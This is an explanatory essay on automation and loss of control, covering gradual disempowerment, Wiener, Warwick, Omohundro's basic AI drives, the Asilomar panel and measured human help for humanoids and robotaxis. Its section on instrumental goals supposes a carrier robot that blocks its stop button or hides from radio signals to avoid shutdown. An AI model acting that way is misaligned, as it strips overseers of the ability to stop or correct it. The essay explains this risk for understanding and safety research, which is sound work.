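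Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable or even get richer but have less and less say in how the economy and the state use resources. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford basic necessities. Good wages in the meantime wouldn't rule out either outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* presents a simplified model in which wages rise while people do the tasks that machines can't, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

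This makes the warning hard to test early. The robot studies found that people lost particular jobs, which falls far short of showing that the economy no longer needs people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. Their argument starts from machines that can replace people in nearly every kind of work, so its strength depends on whether anyone can build them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a related weakness, which is that scenarios of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that technological progress continues without interruption. People who are losing their jobs but can still vote and strike might well interrupt it.

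### Shares, taxes and votes

People who own robots don't need wages from the jobs the robots take. If everyone had shares in the companies that own the machines, cheaper production could make everyone richer. But at a return of 4% a year, an income of $30,000 requires $750,000 in shares, and few factory workers have anything like that. Widespread ownership would therefore need a public fund or a large transfer of shares, and voters or legislators would have to approve either one.

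Ownership may also protect income better than it protects influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. An aristocrat who lost influence to a mill owner could still have a comfortable income from his land. But the example shows that owning today's assets does not guarantee power if tomorrow's wealth comes from something else.

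A government could tax the robots' output and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, among other measures, but they expect such taxes to be mostly a stopgap. Companies would have a growing incentive to avoid the tax, and a country that taxed heavily might fall behind one that didn't. They also argue that under redistribution, citizens whose taxes once funded the government would depend on it for their income, which would give it power over them.

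Depending on the state evidently doesn't make people powerless while elections still work. In many democracies, retired people do little paid work and rely on the state for much of their income, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote. But this example can't settle whether workers replaced by machines would keep political power, because pensioners live in countries that still need everyone else's labour and taxes.

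The vote is probably the best protection, since people don't need a job to vote. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, so such revenue doesn't automatically corrupt a government, although Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its workers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while ministers rely on AI systems to write and interpret the laws, so that voters replace politicians without changing much else. They call for faster and more representative democratic processes, but doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because machines could also influence what voters believe.

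Whether these protections last depends partly on when people secure them. A union can demand a share in the robots while its members can still stop production, and voters can demand a public fund while the government still needs their taxes and military service. Once machines can do the work of both employees and soldiers, people would have to rely on rights they had already won and on officials still willing to respect them.

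## The case that autonomous machines could escape human control

Workers could lose income and power to robots that do exactly what their owners want, but some critics fear that even the owners could lose control of the machines. These critics make at least four arguments, often without distinguishing them. People may depend on machines so heavily that stopping them would do too much harm. A machine may carry out badly chosen instructions before anyone can step in. Armies and companies that keep people in charge of their machines may lose to rivals that don't. Finally, a capable machine may predict that people will switch it off before it finishes its job, and prevent them from doing so.

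### Dependence that people can't afford to reverse

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, later a novelist, wrote under the pen name "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was advancing far faster than plants or animals. He argued that people were driving this evolution by making machines increasingly able to regulate their own operation. He expected people to end up as the machines' domestic animals, living quite comfortably because the machines would need them to supply fuel, carry out repairs and build new machines.

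Butler noted that a growing number of people spent their working lives tending machines. He called on his readers to destroy every machine immediately. If they objected that this was impossible, he wrote, that proved their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but Butler returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed most of their machines out of fear.

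Control depends more on whether people can still change or replace a particular machine than on whether they can give up machines altogether, so his proof is incomplete. People can't give up farming either, but few would say that crops control them. A city can't switch off all its water pumps, but its engineers can shut one down, repair it and buy a different model next time.

The political theorist Langdon Winner developed a more careful version of the argument, one that doesn't involve living machines, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that people who build large technical systems come to adjust their aims to suit the systems, which he called "reverse adaptation". For example, a warehouse manager might first buy carriers that suit the goods, and later refuse to stock goods that don't fit the carriers' racks.

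Suppose the warehouse has just replaced the people who fetched goods on foot. If the carriers cause trouble in the first week, the manager can call those people back the next morning. Five years later, they have found other jobs, and the racks stand too close together for anyone to walk between them. Going back would now take six weeks and, at $100,000 a day in lost sales, cost $4.2 million. A fault in the carriers that costs $1,000 a day would take more than 11 years to add up to that much, so the manager will probably tolerate it. The carriers are no more intelligent than before, but they can now perform much worse before anyone removes them.

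Dependence becomes a loss of control only if each step benefits the person who takes it, the old way of working disappears, and restoring it would leave people worse off than carrying on. The first two conditions are common. The skills of Bainbridge's plant operators faded as they watched automatic equipment, which shows that an alternative can disappear even while the same people still work there. The third condition holds less often, because a manager who can buy another supplier's carriers doesn't need to bring back the old method.

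Winner suggested that people could learn how dependent they were on their systems by deliberately disconnecting some of them for a time. A warehouse that ran one aisle by hand for a week each year would keep a few people in practice, and its manager would learn what returning to manual work would take.

Butler pointed out that machines also depended on people. Until machines could reproduce, they would need people "for even the continuance of their species", so the people who built and fuelled them would have some power over them. That power would disappear if anyone created what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

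### Speed and the wrong purpose

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular argument that people needn't worry about machines because nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. Those who believed this often assumed that people could intervene at any time and change what a machine was doing.

Wiener's counterexample was a program that learned to play draughts. It chose moves by weighting factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. Between games, it reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to match the play that had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. This overstates the case, since a programmer who loses at draughts can still switch off the computer. But the programmer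 can no longer predict the machine's moves, which makes it hard to step in before a bad one.

Wiener compared this to a disorder called ataxia. Patients may have healthy muscles but fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are. A supervisor with a working stop button has a similar problem if nothing indicates when to press it. The damage a machine does before somebody corrects it is roughly

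damage = damage per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop it)

Suppose a faulty software update makes a warehouse carrier put one rack a minute in the wrong place, and a supervisor takes 20 minutes to notice and stop it. One carrier would misplace 20 racks in that time, but 1,000 carriers with the same update would misplace 20,000. Robots move slowly compared with software, but a fleet that runs the same program can make the same mistake all at once. A cautious company would try the update on ten carriers first, which would limit the error to 200 racks.

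Speed does no harm if the machine is doing what people want. Wiener's other premise is that people often give a machine a purpose that differs from the one they have in mind. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, when its owner wanted only as many bottles as people would buy. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he has made far more than he can sell, even though the factory isn't especially fast.

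Wiener's more frightening example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its designers would have to train it on a war game, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's scoring rules didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won the game but destroyed the country. Wiener wrote that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

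Autonomous weapons raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes weapons that, once activated, attack whatever matches characteristics defined in advance. The person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A weapon set to attack anything with the size and heat of a military truck may also attack a tractor. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls such weapons "unpredictable", and Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) contrasts them with a bullet, which follows a predictable path.

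The loss of control that Wiener describes is usually temporary. The bottle maker can stop his factory once he understands what has happened, though he may already be bankrupt. The loss is permanent only if the damage can't be undone, as in a nuclear war.

Energy autonomy can prolong the temporary loss of control, because a flat battery no longer stops a machine that nobody is watching. Suppose the update goes wrong on a Friday evening and nobody looks at the warehouse for 60 hours. A carrier that runs for four hours and then waits for a person to plug it in can misplace at most 240 racks. One that docks itself and works 80% of the time could misplace 2,880.

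### Competition against machines without supervisors

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that economic incentives would keep driving automation and that arms races would push armies to give robotic weapons more and more autonomy. Manuel De Landa had earlier traced, in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), how military computers were moving from advising officers towards carrying out decisions themselves.

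Requiring an officer to approve every shot slows a weapon down, and a remote officer needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. Suppose two countries have equally good drones, so each wins half of their encounters. One then lets its drones fire without approval and wins 90%. The other can accept defeat or do the same. If it does the same, each side again wins half of the encounters, but both now make mistaken attacks that an officer would have prevented. Both are worse off than when they started, even though each government made the best choice available given what the other was doing.

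This result happens only if removing the officer gives a real advantage, neither side can accept losing, and the two sides can't make an agreement they trust. Trust is especially difficult with autonomous weapons, because the same drone could run either program and an inspector couldn't tell which by looking at it.

Competition between companies is easier to restrain. A company can undercut its rivals by removing its last human supervisors, but a law requiring them would apply to every company in the country, and an inspector could count the people on duty. Foreign competitors would be the main difficulty.

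There is no such law for weapons. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work out a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention's members decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

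Armies also have their own reasons to keep people involved, since a drone that attacks its own side's trucks is a poor weapon even if it fires quickly. ABC News reports that, according to activists, armed drones have already chosen and struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but armies haven't deployed them widely. The pressure that Warwick and De Landa described is real, but it hasn't yet led armies to remove people from most decisions to attack.

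Even if competition led a government to let its drones choose all their own targets, the government could still call them back. It would have lost control of individual attacks, but it would lose control of the war only if competition also led it to give up the recall command. That is conceivable, because an enemy who could forge the command could ground the whole fleet. A commander who feared this might make the drones ignore all outside signals, including genuine recall commands.

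John Durant, who reviewed Warwick's book for the *New Statesman*, objected that computers are expressions of human power, since people use them and not the other way round. This is a fair reply to Warwick's more dramatic passages, but it doesn't address the argument about competition. In the drone example, both governments use their machines as they intend, and neither can use them more carefully without putting itself at a disadvantage.

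Warwick's timing was also badly wrong. The book's publicity promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years. That is a good reason to distrust his forecasts of intelligent machines, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on those forecasts.

### Why a machine might prevent people from stopping it

Wiener thought that people wanted a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, and that these two demands were incompatible. He suggested that many clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must have ended up controlling less intelligent masters. The comparison with machines is weak on its own, because a slave has human wants that conflict with the master's, while a machine might have only the goal that people gave it.

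In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", even if their goals seem harmless. These include protecting themselves from harm, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing their goals. The word "drive" is slightly misleading, because the machine doesn't have to feel anything.

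The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea in 2012. He argued that some goals are instrumental, meaning worth pursuing as a means to something else, for a very wide range of final goals. For a robot, these include staying switched on and having a supply of energy. Bostrom also argued that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so an extremely clever machine could still pursue only a trivial goal. If he is right, a machine clever enough to resist people would not necessarily be wise enough to refrain from doing so.

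Suppose a carrier's software picks the plan with the highest expected number of racks moved by the end of the shift. The carrier has 200 racks left to move, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will press its stop button. On average, a press would come halfway through and leave 100 racks unmoved, so the expected loss is five racks. If the carrier could block the button in the time it takes to move two racks, doing so would raise the expected total by three. The software would therefore choose a plan that includes blocking the button, just as it chooses a shorter route, because that plan has a higher expected total.

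Real carriers don't do this, because their planners only compare routes and speeds. To behave as Omohundro predicted, a machine has to choose actions by their expected effect on a goal. Its model of the world has to include itself and the people who might stop it. It also needs a practical way to prevent them from doing so, and enough work left to make the effort worthwhile. With only 20 racks to go, the same 5% chance would mean an expected loss of half a rack, and blocking the button would be a waste of time.

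This last condition makes the tendency different from an animal's instinct to survive. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot recharged only when that let it do more work. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives other exceptions. A system whose goal was to use as few resources as possible wouldn't gather more of them, and a system might destroy itself to make way for a more capable one with the same goal. An open-ended goal, such as keeping a warehouse in order indefinitely, is more worrying because the system always has more work to do, and so always has a reason to protect its ability to do it.

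"Unless explicitly counteracted" is an important qualification. The carrier's designers could subtract ten racks from its score for blocking the button, and it would then leave the button alone. But if the button works by radio, the carrier might spend the shift in a corner with poor reception, because nobody had thought to penalise that. Designers would need to anticipate every way the machine could avoid being stopped, which gets harder as the machine gets better at finding them. They could also try to build a machine that has no preference about being stopped. Researchers have begun testing whether AI systems allow people to shut them down.

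Warwick described another way that machines could come to resist people. If machines could modify themselves, those that happened to change in ways that made them harder to turn off would be the ones still running later. No machine would have to work out that survival was useful. At present, though, selection mostly works in the opposite direction. Butler had already observed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, and warehouse managers don't buy more carriers of the same kind if the first one ignores its stop button. Warwick's process could begin only if machines changed or copied themselves without buyers or engineers choosing between the results.

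In a review of Warwick's book, Medvedev and Aldasheva replied that if some machines turned against people, people could use other machines to fight them. This would work against a single faulty robot, or against one maker's robots if another maker's were sound. It would work less well if most robots ran the same software and shared the same fault.

### How intelligent the machines would have to be

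Only the argument about instrumental goals requires anything close to superhuman intelligence, although fears about robots often seem to depend on it. Wiener wrote in 1960 that machines could outperform people at a task without being more intelligent. Anews points out that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

| Argument | A simple machine that could be enough | Why people don't stop it |
|---|---|---|
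| Dependence | A city's water pumps | They can't manage without it |
| Speed and the wrong purpose | A bottling line with a fixed program | They find out too late |
| Competition | A weapon that fires at anything matching a sensor reading | They would lose to a rival |
| Instrumental goals | A planner that can predict its own shutdown and knows how to prevent it | The machine prevents them |

Someone who thinks very intelligent machines are centuries away can therefore reject the argument about instrumental goals and still accept the other three. Someone else could believe that such machines are coming soon but that competition will do little harm because governments will agree on rules.

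The four dangers also need different remedies. Keeping an alternative ready reduces dependence. Testing a program on a few machines first limits the damage from a wrong purpose, but it won't help a government that is losing a war to faster drones, which needs an agreement with its enemy. None of these measures would reliably restrain a machine that could predict and plan around them.

The dangers can also make each other worse. Campaigners want binding rules before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice", as an Amnesty International official puts it in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Competition could lead armies to adopt the weapons, and dependence could then make them hard to give up. A company hurrying to beat its rivals might skip the tests that would have revealed a carrier avoiding its stop signal, and so release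 a machine that could resist people.

### What the researchers at Asilomar doubted

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel to consider the long-term effects of AI. The panel's task included responding to fears that people might lose control of intelligent computers. In February 2009, 19 of its 25 members met at Asilomar in California.

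Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their interim report as co-chairs, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the panel was sceptical about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The group that studied these fears wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It thought that novelists and futurists dwelt on them and overlooked more immediate problems.

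The panel agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Its members also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and goals, and smoother transitions between automatic operation and human control. These would all help with the problem Wiener described, because a supervisor who understands what a machine is about to do has a better chance of stopping it in time.

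The New York Times opened its account of the meeting by describing the self-charging PR2, which Horvitz and Selman's interim report doesn't mention. The PR2 looked for outlets because its engineers had programmed it to, and it had no plan that unplugging it would have interrupted. But the robot made a vivid opening for an article about losing control, and a machine with instrumental goals would also try to obtain energy.

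The newspaper also reported that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligence but agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. Such weapons make the argument about competition a practical concern, so the researchers' scepticism answers Omohundro much better than it answers Warwick and De Landa.

The interim report gives no probabilities and little of the reasoning behind the panel's doubts. The field's slow progress was probably one reason. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. By contrast, they wrote, the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had recently learned to modify genetic material and urgently needed to agree on precautions. The panel's confidence was reasonable in 2009, but AI no longer progresses slowly enough to support it.

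Some leading researchers have since changed their minds or become much more worried. In March 2023 Selman signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies much of modern AI, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Ng, who had also been on the AAAI panel, still thought such fears were exaggerated.

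Views had also shifted among less famous researchers. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Even so, the results make it hard to describe the field as comfortable, the word the 2009 report had used. By November 2026, a Jamaica Gleaner article about weapons talks mentioned in passing that some experts had warned of AI systems breaking out of human control.

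A panel of leading researchers once wanted to calm fears that machines would escape human control. Many researchers now share those fears, though they still disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Most of the systems that changed their minds were programs, not robots. A program can copy itself to another computer in seconds, but it can't replace a failed power supply or clear a blocked cooling pipe. Unless robots can do that work without help, a program that escaped human control would still need people to keep its computers running.

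## How much human help working robots still need

Robots in paid work still need people to clear jams, answer questions and replace parts, but companies rarely publish how often. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-car companies how often their cars needed human help. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their answers. Makers of humanoid robots tend to publish how many parts their machines have moved instead. Outsiders usually have to estimate how much help robots need from other numbers.

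### What to count

The most direct measure of human help is the number of interventions per hour of work, or per mile for a vehicle. This count doesn't distinguish a ten-second answer from a repair that takes an afternoon, so a fair comparison also needs the minutes of attention people spend and the robot's speed relative to a person doing the same job. A company can raise its reported fan-out, the number of robots one person can oversee, by leaving out the technician who walks the floor. Hours between failures usually refers to hardware failures, so it excludes the times when a robot with working hardware drops a part.

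Companies often publish a success rate, which means little without the number of attempts per hour. A robot that loads one part every 40 seconds makes 90 attempts an hour. If 98% succeed, it fails 1.8 times an hour, or about 14 times in an eight-hour shift. If each failure takes a person three minutes to fix, one person can look after about 11 such robots. A robot with the same success rate might need no help if it notices the dropped part and picks it up again.

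At the same success rate, a faster robot fails more times an hour. At one part every 15 seconds, a 98% success rate means 4.8 failures an hour. To stay at 1.8 failures an hour, the robot would have to succeed 99.25% of the time. A maker that speeds up its robot therefore has to make it more reliable to keep the amount of human help the same.

### Humanoids in factories

Most figures on humanoids at work come from the companies that build or use them. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* covers the Kuavo, a robot from the Chinese company Leju, at ZhaoFeng's wheel-bearing factory. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is the American company Figure's own account of its Figure 02 robot. Jacobs reports that UBTECH gave the Financial Times its estimate for the Walker S2.

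| Robot | Speed against a person | Success rate | Interventions | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuavo | About 40% | Above 98% | Not given | Probably Leju and ZhaoFeng |
| Walker S2 | 30–50% | Not given | Not given | UBTECH |
| Figure 02 | Not given | Target above 99% per shift | Target of zero per shift | Figure |

Fifteen Kuavo robots work at 15 stations and handle more than ten types of part. Each robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15 seconds. In a year the robots ran for about 1,000 hours and loaded over 60,000 parts. If those hours are the total for the group, the robots together worked about half as long as one full-time employee. A skilled worker at full pace could have loaded the same parts in about 250 hours.

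They also averaged one part a minute, which is slower than their cycle time. They apparently spent at least a third of their running time doing something other than loading, perhaps waiting for the production line or for a person to sort out a problem. City News Service reports that the time between failures has met the required standard, but gives no number.

UBTECH aims to raise the Walker S2 to 80% of human efficiency by 2027. An analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets argues that this could be enough, since robots don't take breaks or holidays. He is probably right about work that can continue overnight, such as sorting parts for the next day. On an assembly line the slowest station sets the pace, so a robot at 80% would hold up everyone around it unless a second robot shared its job. UBTECH uses its robots to help build new ones at its factory in Liuzhou, but according to MixNews it hasn't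 disclosed how much of the work they do without human help.

At Schaeffler's factory in South Carolina, Agility's Digit robot carries bins inside an enclosure that keeps people out. The enclosure protects the staff and gives the robot predictable surroundings. It probably also slows each intervention, because somebody has to stop the robot before going in to help it.

Figure reports that its robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, worked ten-hour shifts placing sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. It ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. Figure defines an intervention as a person pausing or resetting the robot. Its goal was zero interventions per shift, but it doesn't report how many there were.

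Each cycle involved three parts and was supposed to take 84 seconds, so the published total of 90,000 parts should have taken about 700 hours. The other 550 of the 1,250 hours may include tests, waiting for the welding machines, slow cycles and stops for help. The robot averaged about 240 cycles a shift, so even if it met the 99% target for correct placement, it could have got two cycles wrong every shift. It could then have avoided interventions only by correcting its own mistakes.

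The most frequent hardware failure was in the forearm, where Figure had packed the wrist's electronics and cables into a hot, cramped space. Figure has since redesigned it, but hasn't said how often it broke. BMW also had to add safety barriers and partitions to the factory and improve its 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that the robot did one operation throughout, while the people around it moved between tasks and dealt with anything unusual.

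BMW has since given Figure's next model, Figure 03, a harder job. The robot takes unsorted parts out of containers and puts them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, as Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (2026). In August 2026, Ulrich Wieland, the plant's head of logistics, said the humanoids were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. He had praised the project in BMW's announcement, so his admission is more believable than a rival's criticism would be.

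Later results look better but cover much less time. In November 2026 Innovation Post's *Novares testa l'umanoide Unitree in fabbrica* described a trial in Spain by Novares, a French maker of plastic car parts. A humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree learned a task from 12 demonstrations in 11 minutes, then did it 200 times in an hour by itself. Learning that quickly would save a lot of the labour of setting up a robot. But even if all 200 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or three failures an hour at the same pace. A robot that fails that often still has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 attempts without a mistake.

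Another humanoid maker, AGIBOT, has proposed measuring useful work instead of machines shipped. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* explains that the company's unit, the "Worken", multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output compared with a benchmark. Ten robots that each work eight hours at half the benchmark would score 40. This improves on counting parts, because slow robots score less. But the score would be the same whether one technician or ten stood by to help, so a buyer would still need to know how many people the robots needed.

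### Driverless taxis and warehouse carriers

Driverless taxis need much less help than humanoids seem to, although they work among pedestrians and other traffic. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

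Waymo won't disclose how often its cars ask for help, but its other figures imply an upper limit on how much they get. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride took at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. The true figure is probably lower, since agents also wait for requests and deal with the aftermath of crashes.

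Agents respond only when a car sends them a question, so the ratio of 43 cars to one agent doesn't mean that each agent watches 43 cars. Some of the 3,000 cars will also be parked or charging at any moment. The agent count leaves out everyone who cleans, charges, repairs and tows the cars.

February's ratio is also out of date. By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September it gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need 467 agents on duty at any time, or nearly 2,000 people working 40 hours a week. If Waymo managed with far fewer, that would be good evidence that each car needed less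 help.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. About three of their crashes killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require and published a list of them so others could check. It raised the human figure for injury crashes because it assumed that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the evidence limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped and because catastrophic crashes are rare. Americans have roughly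 one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even this many miles is too few to compare deaths reliably.

The low rate of serious crashes is mostly evidence about the software, because emergencies usually leave too little time for a remote agent to answer. A safe car may still depend on people, though, since a car could avoid every crash by stopping to ask for help at each junction.

Warehouse carriers are used on a larger scale and have an easier job, because they lift standard racks and never have to grasp loose objects. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed more than a million robots in its warehouses. Warehouse companies also seldom publish intervention rates, but carriers that needed constant help would not have spread so widely. BMW's new project divides the work in a similar way. Humanoids will fill trolleys, which is still experimental, and automatic vehicles will take the full trolleys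 to the assembly line, which is routine.

### Remote advice and remote driving

A remote driver controls a vehicle's steering and brakes from a distance. A remote assistant answers questions, such as whether the cones ahead close the whole lane, while the car's software keeps driving. Waymo's agents give advice that the software can reject. When Waymo uses an agent abroad, the signal typically takes 250 milliseconds each way, so sending an image of the road and getting a command back would take half a second. At 30 miles per hour, the car would travel nearly seven metres in that time, even if the agent reacted instantly. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. If the car has stopped for advice about the cones, the same half-second delay just adds to the passenger's wait.

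The line between the two isn't always clear. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Some of Waymo's American staff can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but the company says they have done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

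Advice can also be dangerous. All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore unsafe guidance, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent when it illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The agent never touched the controls. A company that wants credit for its software's independence should therefore count each piece of advice as an intervention.

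### Demonstrations with a hidden operator

Viewers of a robot video usually can't tell whether the robot is choosing its own movements. An operator out of view can wear a headset that shows the robot's camera feed and move hand controllers that the robot's arms copy. Sims recalls in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that Tesla's humanoids acknowledged at a 2024 event that they relied on human help. In a widely shared video, one of Tesla's humanoids fell over after apparently copying an operator taking off a headset.

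Skeptics can also overestimate how much human help robots get. Sims wrote in the first version of the article that Waymo's cars switched control to remote drivers, and the website later corrected this.

Teleoperation is a sensible way to train a robot. An operator can steer the robot through a short task hundreds of times while it records the movements, and engineers then train software to imitate them. Teleoperation can also help a company sell a robot before it is ready to work alone. The American company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot with what the company calls basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise it in tasks it hasn't learned. Market Business News points out that buyers need to understand when an operator connects and what the robot records in their homes.

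Human help in a demonstration misleads people only when the maker hides it or lets them assume the robot is working alone. A demonstration is more convincing if the maker states who was connected to the robot, lets outsiders choose the objects, and reports every attempt. Showing only the one success in twenty attempts would make even an unaided robot look far more capable than it is.

### Why the remaining cases are hard

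Engineers can remove the most common problems fairly quickly, but a great many rare ones remain. If a robot faces 100 kinds of problem and meets each once in 1,000 hours, somebody has to help it every ten hours on average. If its engineers completely solve ten of those problems, it still needs help about every 11 hours. They may also have to fix each problem after seeing it only a few times.

Factories have many small variations that laboratories don't. When the Kuavo robots arrived at ZhaoFeng, they couldn't hold the parts steadily, so their engineers put them through about 15,000 practice grasps and repeatedly adjusted their grip force and software. Oil on the floor, changes in the light and people walking past also caused trouble. According to Centrum.cz, a humanoid that has learned one job may slow down or stop if a part changes shape or lies in a different position.

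Rodney Brooks, who helped develop reactive robots in the 1980s, thinks touch is the hardest problem. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. These sensors help people feel an object starting to slip and tighten their grip before they drop it. Brooks describes a woman in a Swedish laboratory who took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled with the matches and took four times as long.

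Brooks's main argument is that a robot trained on video lacks much of the information it needs. Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train their humanoids largely on videos of people doing things with their hands, hoping to repeat the success of software that learned to recognise speech or images from huge collections of examples. Brooks replies that those systems didn't learn from raw signals alone. Speech software, for example, first splits sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and play back touch. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

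Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use. He has a financial interest in the question, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. But he has also built robot hands and sold robots to factories for decades, and he is right that video doesn't record force.

The match experiment partly supports his opponents, though. The woman lit the match with numb fingertips in about 28 seconds, so fingertip touch made her faster but wasn't essential. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, which most robots can't do nearly as well. A robot that relied on cameras might likewise manage many jobs slowly, roughly as humanoids in factories do now. But a robot that takes four times as long might be useless in a factory.

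The best reply to Brooks is that engineers can add other sensors and find better ways to learn from them. Figure 03 already has touch sensors and cameras in its hands. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group has built a glove with a robot hand attached. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels forces from its joints, while touch sensors in the robot hand record the contact. Brooks considers this a step beyond video. His account of speech software also suggests that engineers could eventually find a good way to process touch, as they did for sound.

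Results from September 2026 show that learning from people can help robots a great deal. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 software in 30 homes where it had not trained the robots. The robots completed 56% of the trials, which involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained the same way, but without Figure's collection of human behaviour, completed 9%.

This is impressive progress in adapting to unfamiliar places, but it hardly tests Brooks's claim about touch. His colleague Benjie Holson had already identified towel folding as a job that suits robots with poor hands, because they only need to open and close their grip, can see what they are holding, and can be off by a centimetre or more. A better test would be one of Holson's challenges, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and a button done up, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's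 own hand. At a 56% success rate, a household would have to finish or redo nearly half the jobs.

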